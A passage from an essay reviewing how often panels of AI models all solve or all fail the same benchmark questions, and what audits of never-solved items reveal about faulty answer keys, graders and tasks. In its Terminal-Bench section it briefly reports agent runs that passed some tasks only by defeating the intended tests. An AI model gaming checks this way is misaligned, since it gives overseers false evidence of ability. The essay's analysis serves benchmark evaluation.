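Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed.

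At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. The significance statistic in the paper implies that there would have been about 126 such tests, a tenth as many, if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so habits shared by students at one university can't alone explain them.

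Some students made the same mistake. For example, more than one overlooked one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. But a shared mistake didn't always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result when a computer rounds numbers, but there were only eight tests on which this made more than one program fail.

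Knight and Leveson considered three explanations for the common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others. Testing may miss typical human misconceptions while catching more random slips. A flawed specification could mislead everyone, although they thought this unlikely because an earlier experiment had already exposed problems in theirs. The same three explanations could apply to language models, with training data in place of human misconceptions and a defective question in place of a flawed specification.

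Knight and Leveson judged each result against a trusted reference program, so they would have missed any mistake that the reference shared with all 27 versions. Similarly, a benchmark question counts as always solved if its answer key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer.

### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

A common measure of how much models fail together is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models. Eckhardt and Lee already doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, even complete information about every pair doesn't determine the all-wrong rate.

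The proof uses three models that each get half the questions wrong. Any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, the share expected if their errors were independent. The table shows three sets of results that meet these conditions. On questions that only one or two models get wrong, the errors are split equally among the three models.

| All three right | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong (β) |
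|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The three models are fully independent only in the middle row. An evaluator who compared them two at a time would find no correlation in any row, and would miss that the never-solved set is empty in one row and contains a quarter of the benchmark in another. With three models, the pairwise figures determine the combined size of the always-solved and never-solved sets, here a quarter of the questions, but not how many questions are in each.

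The same problem arises with less contrived patterns. On the middle benchmark in the ten-model example, any two models both fail 13% of the questions, and all ten fail 2.1%. Suppose instead that 12.3% of the questions are impossible and that each model fails 8.75% of the time on the rest. Each model still scores 80%, and any two both fail 13% of the questions, but all ten now fail 12.3%, almost six times as many. A modest number of impossible questions can therefore account for nearly all of a large panel's never-solved set while having little effect on the pairwise figures.

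### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen measured β directly, using 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to leading systems of June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models attempted 330 questions from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Every model was wrong on 17 of those questions, which gives a β of 0.052, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.081.

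To find out how much of this the pairwise data could explain, Chen used a statistical model in which each language model gets a hidden score on each question and is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is shared by all the models. Chen set the size of the shared part to match the average correlation between pairs, which gave a predicted β of 0.021, or about 7 questions. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 0.023. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the simpler prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

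The result depends on using the correlation between the hidden scores. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the lower correlation between the right-or-wrong marks. That made the observed rate look 32 times higher than predicted, but most of the discrepancy came from the calculation.

When Chen drew smaller panels at random from the 67 models, the prediction was necessarily exact for two models and fell further below the observed number as more were added. Chen takes this as a sign that some questions are beyond every model in the panel, like the impossible questions in the last example. This explanation fits the data well, but it rests on 17 questions, and Chen doesn't examine what is in them. A wrong answer key, or a correct answer in a form that the grader doesn't recognise, would produce the same pattern.

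Chen's other benchmarks show a similar rate of shared failure wherever the models had to produce their own answers.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.030–0.081 |
| MATH-Hard (harder competition mathematics) | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 | 0.023–0.073 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.026–0.176 |
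| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.03 |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.062–0.220 |

A faulty grader is a less likely explanation for the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests. But five shared failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. In the usual multiple-choice format, each of the 130 questions was solved by at least one model. Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, and a panel of five language models judged whether each answer matched the reference. Among the 79 questions with a complete set of judged answers, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

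Guessing alone could explain why every question in the multiple-choice version was solved by at least one model, since 52 models picking at random among four options would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the questions and models common to both formats, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

The size of the change in β is less certain than the drop in accuracy. The multiple-choice panel had 52 models and the free-response panel 18, with only 11 in both, and a smaller panel tends to have a larger never-solved set in any format. The result also depends on the judges. β falls to 0.038 if one judge's approval is enough for a correct mark, and rises to 0.241 if all the judges have to agree. The true free-response rate is probably higher than 0.127, because the 51 questions that Chen had to leave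 out for lack of complete answers were harder than the rest.

β limits the accuracy of any system that chooses among the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, because such a system can't be right when all the models are wrong. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, which on MATH-500 is 94.8%, with an interval from 91.9% to 97.0%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect choices would add about 11 percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer or gives the models more attempts.

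In a smaller experiment with 15 models, perfectly choosing which model to use for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but none of the four selection methods Chen tried achieved a meaningful part of that gain. One of them, a language model given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, always picked the model with the best overall score.

### What the sets contribute to a ranking

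A question that every model solves adds one point to every score, and a question that none solves adds nothing, so neither affects the ranking. If the 31 always-solved and 4 never-solved questions were removed from the Leipzig test, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 60 of the remaining 65 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have solved 10. The gap between them would widen from 50 to 77 percentage points.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, makes the point more general. It extends the idea of shared difficulty by giving each test-taker an ability, so that models can have different chances on the same question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a standard version of it to language models. If *t* is a model's ability and *b* is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

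P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number *a*, called discrimination, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. When *a* is high, models just above the question's difficulty are much more likely to answer correctly than models just below it. Strong and weak models have almost the same chance when *a* is near zero.

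The theory also measures how much a question helps to estimate a model's ability. This quantity, called Fisher information, is *a*²P(1 − P). It is largest when the model has an even chance of solving the question, and it shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that a model solves 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it solves half the time. Hofmann and colleagues use this measure to choose questions for each model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, their method used fifty times fewer questions than random selection and gave steadier and more valid results.

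The two sets have no effect on rankings by accuracy or by estimated ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) gives the equation that determines each ability estimate. With the questions' properties held fixed, the estimate depends on a model's marks only through their sum, with each mark weighted by the question's discrimination. An always-solved question adds the same amount to every model's sum, and a never-solved question adds nothing.

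This holds only for the models already in the panel. If a new model fails an always-solved question or solves a never-solved one, that question helps place it relative to the others.

### Why their difficulty has no estimate

A panel's results can't show how easy an always-solved question is. Suppose three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 all solve a question with a discrimination of 1. If its difficulty is −2, the chance that all three succeed is 82%. At −5 the chance is 99%, and at −10 it is 99.99%. Each lower value fits the result better than the last, so there is no best estimate. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of a never-solved question rises without limit. We can only infer from the data that an always-solved question is probably easier than a certain level and a never-solved question is probably harder than a certain level.

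Software for these models often reports a finite difficulty anyway, because it includes an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. Hofmann and colleagues express this assumption through prior distributions, and Takayama and Shimizu add a small penalty to stabilize their estimates where the responses provide little information. The reported difficulty of a question in either set depends heavily on the assumption chosen, so two analysts with the same data could give the same never-solved question quite different difficulties.

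More varied models would help. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 11 benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and deliberately included some weak ones, reasoning that strong models alone would solve most questions and obscure the differences between them. Repeating the test with the same models helps less because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it can reduce the noise in each model's results but doesn't add new test-takers. In their simulations, the error in a question's estimated properties fell with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models.

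Even a reliable estimate of difficulty in this sense would only describe how often models fail, whatever the reason. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, which makes sense because a better model doesn't score higher on a question that marks correct answers wrong. But we can only tell whether stronger models do better on a question if some models solve it and others don't, so this warning sign is unavailable for questions that no model solves.

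Zhou and colleagues use a more detailed formula with a minimum success rate, to account for lucky guesses, and a maximum, which they call feasibility, for questions that even an excellent model may get wrong. A defective question would have a feasibility near zero, and a sound but very hard one would have a high difficulty. But when no model solves a question, both descriptions fit the results equally well, as does the possibility that all the models learned the same false fact in training.

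Always-solved questions are ambiguous in the same way, since models get the same marks whether they have the skill, found a shortcut or saw the question in training. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as the text of the question or the models' answers to a reworded version.

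## How many questions all models solve or fail in practice

Researchers have also found large always-solved and never-solved sets in image recognition. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of a small neural network, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the learning rate or the order of the training images. They tested the variants on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network must name the object shown. On average, the variants were right on 69% of the photographs. All 13 were right on 48.2% and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the photographs had been equally difficult and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on less than 1%.

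Meding and colleagues then compared 11 networks chosen to be very different from one another, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. They classed 46.0% of the photographs as "trivial" and 11.5% as "impossible". In their summary, they define trivial photographs as those every network got right and impossible ones as those every network got wrong. But where they report the figures, they write "all except one model", so the shares that every network got right or wrong may be smaller.

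Results shared by all the networks hid differences between them. Meding and colleagues measured how consistently two networks were right and wrong on the same photographs, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 13 variants scored about 0.7. On the mixed photographs alone, many pairs scored close to 0. Selecting those photographs accounts for part of the drop. With only two networks, removing every photograph that both got right or both got wrong would leave only photographs on which they disagreed, however similar they were. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 networks, but it still lowers agreement.

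People shown one trivial and one impossible photograph correctly picked the one that was easier for a network 81.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Impossible photographs more often contained several kinds of object or showed something in an unusual way. Wrong labels accounted for only a small share of the impossible photographs, so most of them seem to have really been hard for these networks.

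### Workplace tasks and formal specifications

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious reading of the request leads to the wrong analysis. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued a former employer. The plan should contain only goals that the engineer can meet alone, because in a legal dispute he could blame colleagues if a shared goal was missed. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan with collaborative goals and scored zero.

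For the eight models that together covered the most tasks, the results were:

| Number of the eight models that passed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| One | 44 |
| Two | 22 |
| Three to seven | 45 |
| All eight | 2 |

The strict pass rule explains some of this. A response must meet every mandatory criterion, and there are usually five. A model that met each one 80% of the time, independently, would pass about a third of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, passed 27.9%. On the tasks it failed, it met about 60% of the less essential criteria.

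Maloo writes that the models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, and concludes that they fail to recognise when those ideas apply. If so, the models have a capability that they don't use unprompted. Giving them the same tasks with a hint would test this explanation, and Maloo lists that experiment as future work. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, but nobody has measured how many of the 110 tasks an experienced professional would pass under the same criteria.

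Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two highest scorers, together passed 82 tasks, but both passed only 26 of them. Maloo takes this as evidence that different models recognise different problems. The small overlap could also come from variation between runs, since Maloo ran each model three times and kept only the run with the best total. Totals varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points between runs, but results on individual questions could have changed more.

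*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that KWBench lacks. It tests whether coding agents can turn 581 programming problems into formal specifications, which are machine-checkable statements of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. For example, if the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a specification that accepts any position of that number is wrong. A specification passes only if it correctly accepts or rejects every test case, including edge cases that human programmers wrote to break one another's solutions.

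Three models from different companies each tried every problem once. All three solved 214 problems, which is 44% of the 486 that at least one solved. None solved the remaining 95. One of the models, GPT-5.3-Codex, made three runs. It solved 202 problems in every run, which is 46% of the 439 it solved at least once. Running one model three times produced about as much disagreement as running three different models once. The comparison is rough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was much stronger than the other two models. But it suggests that if Maloo repeated the test, a different model would solve some of the 44 KWBench tasks that only one model solved.

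A model can also perform unevenly on closely related tasks. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification and asked it to solve the problems themselves in Python. It wrote a correct program for 153, so the difficulty of solving the problems can't explain most of the incorrect specifications.

### What the 42% in the oncology study measures

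In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care. They report that 42.1% of the decisions were answered correctly by none of the models, and 3.9% by all nine. They describe the 42.1% as a boundary that adding more models from the same families can't overcome.

Their scoring program gives each answer one of three main verdicts: correct, partial or incorrect. The 42.1% figure covers the 845 items on which no model received "correct". All nine models received "partial" on 481 of these items and "incorrect" on only nine, so the models were rarely all entirely wrong on them.

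Most of the partial answers were still poor, so the 481 items should not be read as near misses. Scores for how well the content matched the key, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.09 on the 845 items, with a median of 0.

The scoring program may have made the never-solved set somewhat too large. Two oncologists reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 97% and 91% of the "partial" ones. Their disagreements with the program were over whether an answer was partial or correct. A single correct verdict among nine removes an item from the set, so even a small rate of overly strict verdicts could matter. Zhang and colleagues defend their 42.1% figure by noting that the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts in the sample, but the figure depends mainly on the "partial" ones.

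The figure also combines two different sets of questions. The first set has 1,586 questions drawn from the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and 35.7% of these were not solved by any model. The other 419 come from published reports of patients with colorectal cancer, where the share was 66.4%. For those questions, the answer marked correct is the treatment the patient received. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could recommend the standard treatment and still be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report the two sets separately.

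Two other oncologists checked the answer keys for 80 of the 845 items and agreed that two of the keys were wrong. Only three of the 80 items came from case reports, although case reports make up a third of the never-solved set. The check therefore supports the 35.7% figure much better than the 66.4% figure.

Of the guideline items that required sending a patient to another section of the same guideline, 77% were solved by no model, compared with 22% of those about choosing between treatment options at one point in it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shared weakness in judging which clinical pathway applies. Some of the items about moving to another section may also test whether a model knows how the guideline is organised, which isn't quite the same as knowing how to care for the patient.

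### Questions that people find easy

A question in cancer care or research mathematics that no model solves could just be very hard. Questions that no model solves but people answer easily are more revealing, because the usual reasons for calling a question hard don't apply.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions, each with a misleading cue. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. Eight models answered each question several times. All eight solved the same ten questions every time and failed the same three every time.

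One category, actions that sound efficient but defeat their own purpose, included both a question that every model solved and one that none did. Tang concludes that difficulty depends on how the trap is set up in a particular question as well as on the type of trap. This makes it risky to infer from a single question whether a model has a general skill. But each category has only five questions, and they differ in more than their wording, so the contrast doesn't show why models solved one and failed the other.

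The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of runs. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results list 300 answers per model to 100 questions, or three runs per question. If all eight models failed a question in all three runs, 24 in total, their average success rate on it is probably below 12%. With ten runs per model, 80 in total, the limit would be 4%.

All eight models in *BrainBench* come from the Claude and GPT families, so a failure they share may not extend to models from other companies. Tang also reports no human baseline. The questions are meant to be trivial for people, but without one we can't rule out that many people would dispute the expected answer to one of the three questions that no model ever solved.

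Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested people as well as models. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 items that require inspecting a picture closely, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial view. Three participants averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and no item was solved by all six.

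The six models gave 30 correct answers in total, so at least 55 of the 85 items (65%) went unsolved. On five of the 17 task types, no model solved any of the five items in each, while the participants averaged between 4.3 and 5 correct.

The human scores suggest that defective questions don't explain most of these failures. If an answer key were wrong or a picture unreadable, the participants would usually have failed the question too. Longer reasoning didn't help much. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold but improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

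Tools made a larger difference. Three models solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items when Zhang and colleagues let them write and run their own image-analysis code. Claude Fable 5 went from three solved items to 43. Many of the failures therefore apply only to models working from the picture alone, and fewer items would have counted as never solved if tools had been allowed. Even with tools, the models often failed to notice when their code had misread the picture.

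ActiveVision is further evidence that models' capabilities are uneven. GPT-5.5 solved only about one in ten of its visual items, though it was right in about half of its runs on the Leipzig mathematics questions of Stump and colleagues. How easy people find a task is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can do it, and this mismatch appears in models from several companies.

However, a model that fails every time it tries to trace a rope is uneven but not brittle, because its weakness is stable. The *BrainBench* results show more signs of brittleness, since the share of questions that each model solved in every run was 6 to 16 percentage points below its average score. Both benchmarks consist of questions designed to expose weaknesses, so neither indicates how common such failures are in everyday use.

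### The counts side by side

Several other studies report one or both of these counts. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical exam questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions, some with images. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) used puzzles written by people. The table also includes the computer-checked mathematics benchmark *AutoformBench* and the September stage of the Leipzig test.

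| Study | Year | Questions | Models | Runs per model | Answer format | Solved by all | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meding and colleagues, variants of one network | 2021 | 50,000 | 13 | 1 | image label | 48.2% | 14.3% |
| Meding and colleagues, varied networks | 2021 | 50,000 | 11 | 1 | image label | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| Maloo | 2026 | 223 | 8 | best of 3 | workplace document | 0.9% | 49.3% |
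| Agarwal and colleagues, three models | 2026 | 581 | 3 | 1 | formal specification | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, one model | 2026 | 581 | 1 | 3 | formal specification | 34.8% | 24.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, oncology | 2026 | 2,005 | 9 | 1 | structured decision | 3.9% | 42.1% |
| Tang | 2026 | 100 | 8 | 3 or 10 | free text | 10% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ActiveVision | 2026 | 85 | 6 | 1 | number or label | 0% | at least 65% |
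| *AutoformBench* | 2026 | 341 | 9 | 1 | computer-checked proof | 37.8% | 17.3% |
| *Puzzling-Bench* | 2026 | 193 | 9 | | puzzle solution | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| *From Small to Large* | 2026 | 3,076 | 12 | | multiple choice | 47.1% | 3.5% |
| *HyperBrowseComp* | 2026 | 423 | 5 | 1 | answer found online | | 57.7% |
| Stump and colleagues, September | 2026 | 100 | 9 | 1 | number or formula | 31% | 4% |

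The share of questions that every model solves ranges from zero to almost half, and the share that no model solves ranges from 3% to about two thirds. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose the questions and models and what they counted as a success.

### What moves the counts apart from capability

As in the Leipzig test, the weakest model limits the size of the always-solved set and the strongest limits the never-solved set. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the weakest of 14 models solved none of one set of 25 problems and the strongest solved all of them, so no problem was always-solved or never-solved. On an easier set of 52 problems, 11 of the 13 models solved at least 45, but the weakest solved only 11, so at most 11 problems were always-solved. Leaving out the two weakest models would raise that limit to 45.

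A single strong model can affect the number of unsolved problems just as much. In the specification benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 problems that neither of the other two models did. Without it, the number of problems that no model solved would rise from 95 to 179, or from 16% of the benchmark to 31%.

Adding models lowers the never-solved count less when they all solve the same questions. In *AutoformBench*, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, and the other eight models together added one more. For most pairs of models, the higher scorer solved at least 95% of the tasks the lower scorer solved. In *KWBench*, by contrast, the best model passed 61 tasks and the eight-model panel together passed 113. Expanding that panel to all 16 models lowered the never-solved count only from 110 to 107, partly because Maloo had chosen the eight for their coverage. In *HyperBrowseComp*, 49 questions were each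 solved by only one of the five models, so removing a model at random would add about ten questions to the never-solved set on average.

A newer model doesn't always add more solved puzzles to a panel than its predecessor. In *Puzzling-Bench*, adding Claude Opus 4.8 to a panel that already included GPT-6.1 added 18 puzzles to those solved by at least one model. Using its successor, Opus 5.5, instead would have added 12. Opus 5.5 did not solve 15 of the 127 puzzles that Opus 4.8 had solved, but the results don't distinguish lost abilities from bad luck in a particular run.

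More runs can only shrink the always-solved and never-solved sets, but studies also differ in how they combine attempts. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, counts a puzzle as solved if a model succeeds with the clues in any order. This makes the never-solved set smaller and the always-solved set larger than testing a single order would.

The share of puzzles that every model solves also depends on how missing answers are counted. *Puzzling-Bench* tested its models on 255 puzzles but based its counts on the 193 for which no model's run ended in an error. If it had kept the other 62 and treated errors as failures, the share would have been 19.6% instead of 25.9%.

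The sets depend on the answer format, which affects guessing, and on how strict the grader is. In the specification benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 57.8% of the problems when the tests checked that its specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. It would have passed 76.6% if the tests hadn't checked for rejection.

Many benchmark designers remove easy questions, as the Leipzig organisers did, or replace them when models improve. The engineering benchmark added a harder set because the best models had done too well on the first. But the medical exam questions came from existing benchmarks, and nearly half of them were solved by all twelve models.

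### What a count can be compared with

The two medical studies in the table put the never-solved share at 42.1% and 3.5%, but they used different panels of models and different kinds of questions. The exam questions offered a choice of answers, while the oncology items required a structured decision that matched a guideline or a published treatment. The gap therefore doesn't show that one group of models was twelve times worse at medicine. For the same reasons, the 49.3% in *KWBench* and the 17.3% in *AutoformBench* don't show that workplace judgement is harder for language models than advanced mathematics.

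Comparisons are more informative when only one thing changes. Agarwal and colleagues used the same problems and tests for three models and for three runs of one model, which showed how much of the disagreement could come from chance. ActiveVision used the same items for people and models, so defective questions are unlikely to explain the gap between them. Counts for different categories within one benchmark can also be useful if the categories share a grading standard, which the guideline and case-report items in the oncology study do not.

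The share of the best model's failures that all other models in the panel also fail indicates how much those models could add to the best one. In *AutoformBench*, the best model failed 60 tasks, 59 of which every other model also failed. In the specification benchmark, the best model failed 129 problems, 95 of which (74%) the other two also failed.

The number of questions that all models solve or fail can also help designers judge whether a benchmark suits the models it tests. In *The Shared Word*, only four puzzles went unsolved across 27 combinations of models and settings, and four were solved in all 27. Its designers welcome this because nearly every puzzle then helps distinguish one model from another. A stronger or weaker group of models could all solve, or all fail, many more of the same puzzles.

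## What experts find when they check the never-solved questions

Scores alone can't show whether a never-solved question is hard or faulty, so several research groups checked such questions individually in 2026. The share they found defective ranges from a few per cent to nearly all. Much of that spread comes from how they selected the questions, who judged them and what they counted as a defect.

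### Disputed answer keys

In *From Small to Large*, twelve models each answered 3,076 medical exam questions once. All twelve were right on 1,448 questions and all twelve were wrong on 107. Most of the 107 came from two of the study's four benchmarks. MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, supplied 48, and PubMedQA, which asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, supplied 42. The US licensing exam supplied only 12, although it had the most questions overall.

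On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer, and it wasn't the one in the key. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage everyday tasks, is adequate on its own as a measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Another question depends on a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In a third, a typo has garbled the option that the key marks as correct.

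A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys. It received the 107 questions mixed with 445 on which the four best models disagreed and 60 picked at random from those that every model solved. It saw each question, its options and its key, but not the question's group or the models' answers. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection and upheld it only if they also rejected the key.

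| Questions | Number | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed | All doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by no model | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 | 65 (61%) |
| Best four models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by every model (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit classified only 18 of the 107 answer keys as plainly wrong. Most of its other objections were that the question was unclear or had more than one reasonable answer.

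No clinician settled any of these cases. The second reviewer, itself a language model, gave the same answer as the other models on 45 of the 94 questions where they largely agreed. This could mean that the answer key is wrong, or that the reviewer had learned the same mistake from similar text. *From Small to Large* therefore describes the questions as needing review rather than as confirmed errors.

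Removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points and left their ranking unchanged, except that it separated two tied models. Only the 60 questions on which the best models disagreed could have affected the ranking, because no model solved the other 65.

In the oncology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, specialists rejected only two of the 80 answer keys they checked, perhaps because it is easier to copy a treatment guideline correctly than to write an exam question.

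### Questions with missing information

A question can have a correct answer key but leave out information needed to reach the answer. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,198 multiple-choice questions for *FINEXAM-10K* from preparation materials for the Chartered Financial Analyst and Financial Risk Manager exams. Before they tested any models, a reviewer with training in the relevant exam checked each question, and the lead curator then checked them all again. The reviewers corrected 36 keys and revised the wording or options of 221 questions, so wrong keys should be rarer here than in most benchmarks.

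Seventeen models each attempted every question once, and all of them failed the same 188. The lead curator checked these and the other hard questions by hand to see whether each contained everything needed to answer it. Among the 188 that no model solved, 141 (75%) did not. Finance exams often attach several questions to one case description or table, and many questions had lost this shared material when they became separate entries in the dataset. Lin and colleagues stress that the original exam questions may be sound.

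Missing information doesn't fully explain why no model solved these questions. If the models had guessed independently because of it, all 17 would have missed a given three-option question only about once in a thousand times. Something in the remaining text must have led the models towards a wrong option. On 41 of the 188 questions, all 17 chose the same wrong option.

### Graders that reject correct answers

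Some failures occur only because the grader doesn't recognise a correct answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates these grader errors from "benchmark errors", which are faults in the questions or answer keys. The study started with the failures of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The original graders rejected its answers to 250. The model had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, but only one on the other two benchmarks. Other models, or the same model on another attempt, might have solved some of the 250.

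Physics PhD students reviewed the rejected answers. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI. If the question or reference solution was defective, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they recorded a grader error if the model's answer was right and a model error if it was wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions attempted | Answers rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
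|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare answers using fixed rules. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the key gives √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader gave the answer no credit. A better grader would fix such cases without any change to the question.

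In HLE-Physics, the physics part of an expert-written benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, the grader was, by contrast, usually right about whether an answer matched the key, but the key or the question was often faulty. One reference solution has the correct algebra but an arithmetic error, so its answer is −√2 instead of 2 − √2. In PRISM-Physics, one question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving the electron's speed or the distance.

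Only 12 of the 250 cases count as model errors, but the model may have made mistakes in more of them, because a defective question counts as a benchmark error even if the model's reasoning was also wrong. The classifications are uncertain too. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third review settled. The other 54 cases had only one reviewer. The AI's preliminary review may have influenced the students' judgements.

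In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combined 18 benchmarks containing 23,250 questions about images. Twelve models all failed the same 695 questions, and manual checks confirmed that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. Defects included wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and graders that can't reliably match a correct answer to the key.

Yuan and colleagues first used simple rules to pick out questions that might be defective, such as those that every model failed. Five models then assessed each one in two rounds, and human experts reviewed those that at least three models labeled defective. The experts would not have seen a defect that most of the models missed, so the true share of defective questions could be higher than 27.8%.

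### Tasks that cannot be completed as supplied

Agent tasks can fail in more ways, because they also depend on software, files and a working test machine. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) studied records from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning no agent passed them in an ordinary run.

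The audit relied mainly on records of test runs rather than on specialists solving the tasks. In some runs, the developers had submitted the task author's own solution to see whether the tests accepted it. In others, they had submitted an empty solution, which the tests should reject, or told an agent to pass by any available route. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each task in the first category it fitted, using the following criteria.

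| Category | Criterion | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Unreliable infrastructure | Technical faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploiting the tests | There is firm evidence that a run defeated the intended check | 4 |
| Candidate for real difficulty | The author's solution passed every time it was run | 78 |
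| Undecided | The records don't show whether the task can be solved | 21 |

Agents can score zero on a task for very different reasons. They failed iron-codex in all 33 runs, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although its author's solution works. They also failed pipeline-tied-weights in all 18 runs, but there the infrastructure broke down before they could do any substantial work, so the result provides no information about their abilities.

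Lue Chee Lip and colleagues do not claim that all 78 candidates are truly hard. For 53 of them, the evidence includes only one run of the task author's solution. A successful run shows that the task can be done, but not that the tests would accept a different correct solution, or that the agents failed at the part meant to be hard. The author's solution would also pass if the instructions left out something only the author knew. They suggest giving agents small hints to detect such cases, but leave that experiment for later.

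### How many questions survive an audit

The table compares the five audits. "Defective" includes grader errors and technical faults as well as problems with the question or answer key.

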